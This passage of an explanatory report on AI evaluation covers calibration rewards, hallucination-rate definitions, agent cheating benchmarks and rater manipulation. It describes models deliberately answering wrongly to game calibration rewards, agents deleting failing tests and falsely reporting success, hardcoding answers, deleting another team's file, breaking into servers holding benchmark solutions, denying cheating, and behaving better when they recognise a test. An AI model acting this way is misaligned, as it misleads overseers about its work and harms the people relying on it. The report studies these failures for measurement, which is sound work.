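Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, so that the model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty. With open rubrics, their remedy raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they told the model to pick the better of its two answers, so the gain there did not come from abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

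People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that does well with open rubrics, which state the penalty, may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Somebody also has to choose a penalty that suits the question, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry.

### Calibration error and proper scoring rules

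A model can also state how confident it is and leave the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. The usual measure of such statements is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

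Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50 per cent, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can be a coincidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model that stated 85 to 100 per cent confidence in almost every answer. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because about 90 per cent of its answers there were right. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, its ECE was 0.37. Its confidence also did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a correct answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence.

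The Brier score, introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, judges each answer separately. If q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is (q − a)², and lower is better. When the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and a, the expected penalty for a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when the model claims 0 per cent confidence. The logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper, but its penalty has no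 upper limit.

The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the model's stated confidence. It is largest when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Making an answer certain to be right is hard, but any model can bring the term to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

### Training on calibration alone

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer correctly, then continued training it with calibration, measured by the Brier score, as the only reward. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated even though none of its answers were correct.

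| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Brier only, whole reply | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier only, confidence and the analysis behind it | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training only the part of the reply that assesses confidence avoided the collapse, because the reward could no longer change the answers. Adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness worked even better and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

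The improvement shrank on unfamiliar material. On six other datasets, the model trained with the combined reward had an average ECE of 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness, but still too high for users to take its stated confidence literally. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers. Developers can check for this without an answer key by asking the same question several times. If only one answer can be right, the average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1.

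### Rewards that do not pay for deliberate errors

Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent the collapse. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the problem confidence reward hacking. The model gives up or answers wrongly on purpose, because it can predict more easily whether an answer is correct when the answer is sure to be wrong than when it might be right.

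Write f(c) for the reward when an answer given with confidence c is correct, and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. Tan and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- **Proper scoring.** If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) is highest when c = p.
- **Best effort.** The expected reward for an honest attempt, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

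The best-effort condition matters because a model can always lower its own chance of success. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right can reduce it to 20 per cent by answering with gibberish half the time. If accurately stating 20 per cent confidence brought a higher average reward than accurately stating 40 per cent, the reward would favour gibberish.

Consider a family of rewards called Brier-k, which give 1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −kc² for a wrong one. The number k sets how much calibration counts relative to correctness. An honest attempt then earns, on average,

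p − kp(1 − p)

This equals p² for Brier-1 and 2p² − p for Brier-2. For a question that the model has a 0.3 chance of getting right, the results are:

| Strategy | Brier-1 | Brier-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, confidence 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, confidence near 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The model should try to answer correctly under Brier-1, but under Brier-2, if its chance of success is below one half, it does better by writing nonsense and saying it is wrong. For any k above 1, deliberate error scores better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 1 − 1/k. Adding the logarithmic score to a reward of 1 for correctness is worse than Brier-2, because it favors deliberate error whenever that chance is below about 0.65.

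The safe rewards are closely related to the exam penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold t at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)). The model answers if its confidence is above t and abstains otherwise, and the examiner applies a penalty of t/(1 − t) to errors. The model's average score is then exactly Brier-1. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting slightly weaker versions of their conditions has this form, for some choice of weights and with fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

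### How often models exploit the flaw

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, with several of these rewards. One dataset was HotpotQA-Modified, in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Brier-1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Brier-2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
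| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

Brier-2 cut accuracy by 16 per cent on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model could reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model stops answering the hardest questions, so this failure is easy to miss. Developers can detect it by comparing accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained only for correctness.

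A flawed reward does not always do damage. Brier-2 reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of maths problems, but barely affected it on BigMath, another such set, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues found similar variation with the logarithmic score. It made a model give up entirely on a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, but on HotpotQA the model kept an accuracy of 59.5 per cent. Neither team can yet predict when a model will learn to exploit the flaw, so a successful trial on one dataset does not show that a flawed reward is safe on another.

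The three conditions do not guarantee good training either. They describe what the best possible model would do, and training may not find that model. Training with one reward that meets all three, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, produced an accuracy of 0.331 on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 0.531 for a reward based only on correctness.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

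Instead of asking a model to report its confidence, a user can set a target, such as 90 per cent, and the model answers only if it is at least that likely to be right. Penalising wrong answers by p/(1 − p) should in theory teach a model to do this for any target p, but earlier researchers who tried it found that the model behaved the same whatever the target was.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a step in Group Relative Policy Optimisation. The standard version subtracts the average reward for a group of replies from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the division, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases,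 so the size of the penalty has no effect. Groups with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would have kept some information about the penalty's size, but they were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, a few very large penalties can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which does not affect when answering is worthwhile.

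Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the resulting model's abstentions from about 19 to 49 per cent of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68 to 81 per cent. These are averages over eight benchmarks for a model based on Qwen3-4B. Multiplying them suggests that wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 per cent of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 55 to 41 per cent.

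At a target of 0.9, however, the model should have been right at least 90 per cent of the time when it answered, but it was right only 81 per cent of the time. A user can make the model more cautious by raising the target, but cannot rely on it to reach that accuracy.

### Abstention as a strategy

A model can learn to abstain for bad reasons if its reward does not depend on giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk prove this for rewards like theirs, which gave a legal model higher scores for citations, jargon and length. If the model can write equally impressive text with or without a conclusion, never committing to a conclusion is an optimal strategy.

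They also logged a "true reward", not used in training, that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

That flat line understates how much the model changed. It almost stopped answering the test questions, which cut wrong answers from 40 to 4 per cent but also reduced correct ones. Its average true reward therefore fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03. The model had been doing little better than a coin toss on these yes-or-no questions, so it lost almost no reward when it stopped answering them. Developers who penalise errors should therefore also track how many questions the model answers.

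Accuracy among answered questions is a poor measure of reliability. It rose on the main test, but on another set of 84 questions the trained model answered only five and got one right. Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding correctness, or at least a properly formatted answer, so that avoiding the question lowers the model's reward.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Published hallucination rates for the same replies can differ several-fold because evaluators divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

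*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual benchmark that penalises wrong answers and leaves abstentions at zero. Its main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' results, at 67 per cent, and an index of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly, which gives three possible rates:

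| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 24% |
| Questions answered either correctly or wrongly | 26% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 73% |

Artificial Analysis uses the last definition, which divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Its rate shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. Kalai and colleagues use the same term for the share of all questions answered wrongly. A reader who compared the two figures would think that one model hallucinated three times as much as another when they were equally accurate.

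The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. These cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100 per cent. The model got about 40 per cent of all questions wrong, which is 88 per cent of the 46 per cent it failed to answer correctly.

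A low rate by Artificial Analysis's definition is weak evidence of knowledge, because a program that always answers "I don't know" would score 0 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the autumn results, at 1 per cent.

The definition can also penalise learning. If Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1 per cent of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer, it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 24/33 to 24/32, or from 73 to 75 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent in the firm's overall index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from one, a weight of 5 per cent. If these enter the index as plain percentages, their combined contribution would fall from 8.06 to 8.05 points despite the extra correct answers. Evaluators can avoid this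 confusion by publishing the numbers of correct, partial, wrong and declined answers, from which readers can calculate any rate they need.

### Partial answers, noisy grading and justified abstention

Tan and colleagues analyse rewards that treat every answer as either right or wrong. A biography with nine correct facts and one false date is neither, and a single confidence figure for the whole text would not show the reader which fact to check. Phrases such as "I would guess" are also hard to score, because they express uncertainty without a number.

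Grading errors distort confidence too. Suppose a grader accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, the grader accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73 per cent, of its answers. A proper scoring rule then teaches the model to state 73 per cent confidence, which understates how often it is right. Damani and colleagues found that noisy grading could also destabilise training on maths problems. They therefore kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly, but most questions people ask can't be checked this way.

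It is also not settled how to reward a model that is right to abstain. When a question lacks necessary information, the model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with a confidence near 0 and explain what is missing. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. Their rewards treat "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so a model that gives this answer with a confidence of 0 gets the same reward whether the question was unanswerable or the model did not try. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know in advance which questions have an answer the model could have found.

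## Measuring reliability by completed tasks

AI agents often do work that evaluators cannot compare with an answer key, such as repairing a program or clearing space on a disk, so evaluators check whether the task ended in the right state. For code, they usually run unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the code and compare its output with the expected output. For other tasks, they might check that a file exists or that the disk has enough free space.

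Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that passing unit tests is only a proxy for working code. The score records the end state but not how the agent reached it, so an agent can pass an incomplete check without doing the work properly. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, although they often disagree about whether the agent knowingly broke a rule.

### Passing the check without doing the work

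An agent that can edit its own tests can remove one that fails. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

An agent can also write code that works only for the known tests. Suppose a program should sort any list of numbers, and the tests try three lists. Code that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers passes every test but can't sort any others. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that lets coding agents store answers or edit the tests, reports explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

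Agents sometimes complete a task by looking up the answer. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that its evaluators did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real setting. Some agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, searched a project's history and found information about later versions of the code. NIST also describes tests by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when they lost access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

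An agent may reach the stated goal but damage something nobody measures. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A scorer that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

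A defence against one of these problems may not prevent another. Keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them does not stop it from storing the answers. Hidden tests expose stored answers, but hidden tests of free disk space would not reveal the other team's loss.

### What the ExploitGym score was meant to show

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems built from real software flaws. The score was meant to measure how well a model can turn a given flaw into a working attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models instead broke out of their test environment and into the servers that held the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI said the models had obtained secret information they could use to cheat the evaluation.

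ExploitGym's scorer checks for a flag, secret text that proves the agent ran its own code on the target. A separate check tests whether the agent used the flaw it was given, because agents sometimes get the flag through an easier flaw. A stolen solution could pass both checks, since it would use the right flaw. The break-in was strong evidence that the models could attack real systems, but a score from stolen solutions would not show whether the models could have solved the 898 problems themselves.

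### How evaluators detect cheating

Asking an agent whether it cheated on a task is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

To check whether an agent took a shortcut, evaluators can read the record of its actions or have an LLM judge read it, but both methods miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts, so an agent that finds a different one may still look honest.

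Another method is to set tasks that no agent can complete honestly, so that any pass must involve cheating. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and that some leading models cheated in most cases. These rates probably overstate how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks, because impossible tasks always leave models stuck, and Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

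NIST also used an AI tool to search old test records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases, so the figures are counts of detected cheating, not estimates of how often a model cheats.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

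Twenty models have scores so far. The figures below for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models are from Gray Swan's own page, and Faisal reports the rest:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

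The differences between the best models are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which includes the scores of several other models near the top. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between those models and the two at the bottom.

Two agents with the same average of about 4 per cent can also behave very differently. One might cheat in every run of a single scenario and never in the other 24, while another might cheat in one run out of 25 whatever the scenario. A company whose work resembles that single scenario should not choose the first agent, despite its low average. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check how an agent's cheating is distributed.

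Faisal says GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, which cannot be right because a single scenario is 4 per cent of the total. Gray Swan's definition refers to runs.

### The chess experiment

Three weeks before the tracker appeared, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reported a very different result for an earlier Astra model. Hoang repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which the model had to play chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability" to play, and only a win would score. Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, was available in the same environment but was not mentioned in the prompt. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed its use of the engine in its final report.

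Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition: the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid engines or other tools. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. With so few games, the true rate of engine use could be as high as about 45 per cent, which is still far below 20 out of 20.

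A smaller change had a similar effect. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. A linked file that said only "Your own knowledge" was less effective, at three out of ten. Hoang had first tried 41 wordings three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games apiece. The new games matter because some wordings probably did well by luck in the first three.

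#### Did the model cheat?

Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could plausibly treat the tools in its environment as part of its ability. If it had understood the rule and ignored it, changing one or two words should have made little difference.

Astra's silence about the engine is weak evidence against this innocent reading. A player who thought an engine was allowed would have no reason to hide it, but Astra may not have been hiding it, since the prompt never asked how it had played.

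Brendan Long, a reader of the post, objected that an AI that needs such exact instructions is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which one worked, but someone using an agent for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

Hoang's distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model defies instructions. Long's objection matters more for measuring reliability, because a user who wanted an unaided game did not get one in either case. Evaluators can serve both purposes by testing each task with a vague rule and an explicit one, then reporting the two rates separately. The rate under the explicit rule is better evidence of defiance, and the rate under the vague rule shows how well the model infers what people want.

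#### When the rules are clear

Clear instructions don't always work as well as they did in the chess games. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

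Cheating that continues after an explicit ban is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Unclear rules may have caused much of the cheating under the ordinary prompt, but a threat of failure could also deter a model that had already understood the rules.

What evaluators say about grading can also encourage shortcuts. In an experiment in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents also copied one another's shortcuts.

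### Comparing rates between tests

Astra's 100 per cent in the chess games does not contradict GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent on Gray Swan's tracker. The versions differ, and so do the tasks. But the comparison shows how much one ambiguous task could change an average. Suppose Gray Swan added the chess game as a 26th scenario and GPT-6.2 Astra used the engine every time. Its score would become

(25 × 0.8 + 100) / 26 ≈ 4.6%

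That is slightly worse than the two Claude models' current scores. If the scenario used the explicit definition and the model did not use an engine, the score would stay at about 0.8 per cent. The wording of a single scenario could therefore determine which company's model appears to cheat least.

Gray Swan's tracker and a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing are both meant to measure models' tendency to cheat, but they give different results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two models are tied on the tracker. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from the Goodhart Labs benchmark, in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent.

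Part of the reason may be that models recognise some tests more easily than others. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. On a programming task not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

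Published cheating rates also use different denominators. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks under the ordinary prompt but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore 15.4 per cent of all runs and 37.1 per cent of passes. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all records in one case and 3.4 per cent of successful records in another. Those audits covered other models and detected cheating differently, so the higher rates in Kouremetis's study do not show that cheating became more common.

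The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed. They generally did on the "impossible" benchmarks, but on Gray Swan's test Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the older Opus 5.

### How training turns a chance exploit into a habit

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments on where exploits come from. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen trained language models with reinforcement learning in four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole:

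- Models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles, and learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.
- Models graded their own answers, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to claim that every answer was correct.
- The reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text, and models learned to increase the overlap at the expense of a useful summary.
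- Models submitted code in a file that also had a field for the score, and learned to change the score without solving the task.

In the games with different writing styles and self-grading, models first found the exploit by chance. The reward then made it more frequent until it became the usual strategy. In the summary game, the reward favoured the exploit from the start, so models didn't need to find it by chance.

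Even a very rare exploit can come to dominate a model's replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 uses an exploit that scores 1, while every other reply scores 0. Under the earlier formula for the KL penalty, with β = 0.1, the exploit makes up about 96 per cent of replies at the optimum. Training may stop short of the optimum, but the reward pushes it strongly in that direction.

The self-grading game also shows why occasional audits may fail. Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 point if nobody audits it and loses c points if somebody does, while admitting an error earns 0. If the share of answers audited is a, a false claim earns on average

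(1 − a) − ac

If a developer audits 10 per cent of answers, lying increases the expected reward unless the penalty is at least 9 points. A developer who cannot audit more often therefore has to make the penalty much larger than the reward.

IBM Research reports that exploits learned in one game could transfer to new tasks and helped models discover other exploits sooner. Training a second model on a cheating model's output also made the second model cheat more often. The exploits often appeared while models were making real progress, so a developer who saw task performance improve might not look for cheating.

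Chen's team presents this as a broader problem than reward hacking, because a flawed environment can cause it even when the reward is correct. That description fits some of the four games better than others, since word overlap is a poor reward for a summary in any environment. The team also built in the loopholes deliberately, so the results show that ordinary training can amplify an available exploit, but not how often real training environments contain one.

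### What users report

Reports from users can reveal failures that no benchmark designer thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 such reports, published from posts on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. An LLM classifier labelled them, sometimes with several labels each. Some of the shares are:

| Kind of failure | Share of reports |
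|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 1.2% |

About 79 per cent of the reports describe negligible harm or minor, recoverable losses. The classifier rated 121 reports (3.4 per cent) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It put 43.1 per cent under "other misalignment", so the categories leave much of the material unexplained.

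The collection is useful for choosing what to test. Destructive actions, for example, are common enough among the reports that a benchmark which checks only the finished task would miss an important kind of failure. But the reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from, so they cannot show how often agents fail. More reports in a month might only mean that more people were using agents or posting about them. What users notice also distorts each failure's share of the reports. Someone whose tests all pass has little reason to check whether the agent tampered with them, so test tampering may be much more common than 1.2 per cent suggests.

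A sample of sessions with a known total gives a better idea of frequency. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research lab Transluce and found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2 per cent of them. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so other users' rates may differ.

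## Who controls the measure

A published cheating rate depends on the agent, but also on who wrote the scenarios and who chose which sessions to count. Every measure of harm, consent or reliability similarly depends on the people who define the concept, write and label the items, pay for the test, see it before others do, decide which results to publish and can change the rules. A party with a stake in the score can capture the measure through any of these roles.

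Companies run many tests of their own models because they have the models, the money and the expertise. A stake in the results does not show that anyone abused their position. It is more useful to ask what each party could change and whether anyone else could have noticed.

### Defining the concept

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it, then over N words

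perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.67.

Developers usually want a model to look good on a test, but a limit on capability gives them a reason to make it look weak. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to solve problems without making it better at predicting text.

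Flattening a model's predictions can make it look less capable than it is. If the probability it gives each correct word falls from 0.8 to 0.6, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.67. But the correct word is still the most probable one, so a model that always picks the most probable word writes the same text. An evaluator could detect this by sharpening the predictions again, but that requires access to the model, not just the reported perplexity.

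The company also chooses the text its models are tested on. OpenAI published a record of its models' progress at predicting OpenAI's own code, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called an excellent sign. Because the code is private, competitors can't train on it, which protects the test, but they also can't repeat the measurement.

Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would also bind, so both sides have an interest in which measure is chosen. That is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it. He also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

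### Writing the questions

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its own staff used the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

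METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. Anthropic, however, had based the conclusion on a survey that could not support it. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to ask for a better survey, which Anthropic would need once its models became more capable.

### Labelling

Human labels define what a reward model should learn, but the model's scores do not always match them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained partly on 160,800 of Anthropic's published comparisons. In 26 per cent of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the reply the human rater had rejected. In 8 per cent, an earlier version had agreed with the rater, and training reversed the ranking.

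Some of the human labels may be wrong. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to assess the same replies. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human rater in 86 per cent of pairs where both versions of the reward model also agreed with the rater, but in only 34 per cent of pairs where neither version did. It could also rate a pair as a tie, so the remaining pairs were not all disagreements. A developer who let GPT-4 Turbo overrule the raters might correct some mistakes, but would also let the company that trained it influence the contested cases.

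#### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also misreport on purpose. Suppose five people rate how harmful a reply is from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median, or middle value, are both 4. The person who believes the answer is 6 wants a higher result and reports 10 instead:

| Report by the fifth rater | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.0 | 4 |
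| 10 (exaggerated) | 4.8 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 3 |

Exaggerating moves the average towards the result this rater wants but does not change the median. The rater can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which moves it away from that result. A method is strategy-proof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median has this property when raters judge on a single scale and each wants the result as close as possible to their own view. The median does not protect against someone who controls three of the five accounts.

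Most preference data consist of comparisons, where raters can't exaggerate a number but can vote against their real opinion. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They could identify which model wrote a reply more than 95 per cent of the time. In an offline simulation, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. They worked with the site's developers on defences.

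#### What strategy-proof methods cost

The median uses less of the information in honest ratings than the average does. If raters' errors follow a normal distribution and the group is large, the median's typical error is about 25 per cent greater, so a developer needs roughly 157 raters to get the precision that an average gives with 100.

The median can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a reply insults a group that includes 30 of 100 raters, who honestly score its harmfulness at 9, while the other 70 score it at 1. The average is 3.4, but the median is 1, the same as if the reply had bothered nobody.

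Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with ordinary training methods, one dishonest rater can pull a model arbitrarily far from what would serve the whole group. Fully strategy-proof methods, under which raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, can also perform poorly. In the worst case, any such method achieves only 1/k of the benefit of the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is a tenth.

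That is a worst-case bound and does not predict the usual loss. Buening and colleagues also propose a compromise based on medians that is approximately strategy-proof. Its result approaches the best possible as raters and comparisons increase, provided the data cover the relevant kinds of reply. A company that hires and monitors its own raters may reasonably prefer the average. The case for a median is stronger when anyone can vote and some voters have a product to promote.

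### Paying for a test and seeing it early

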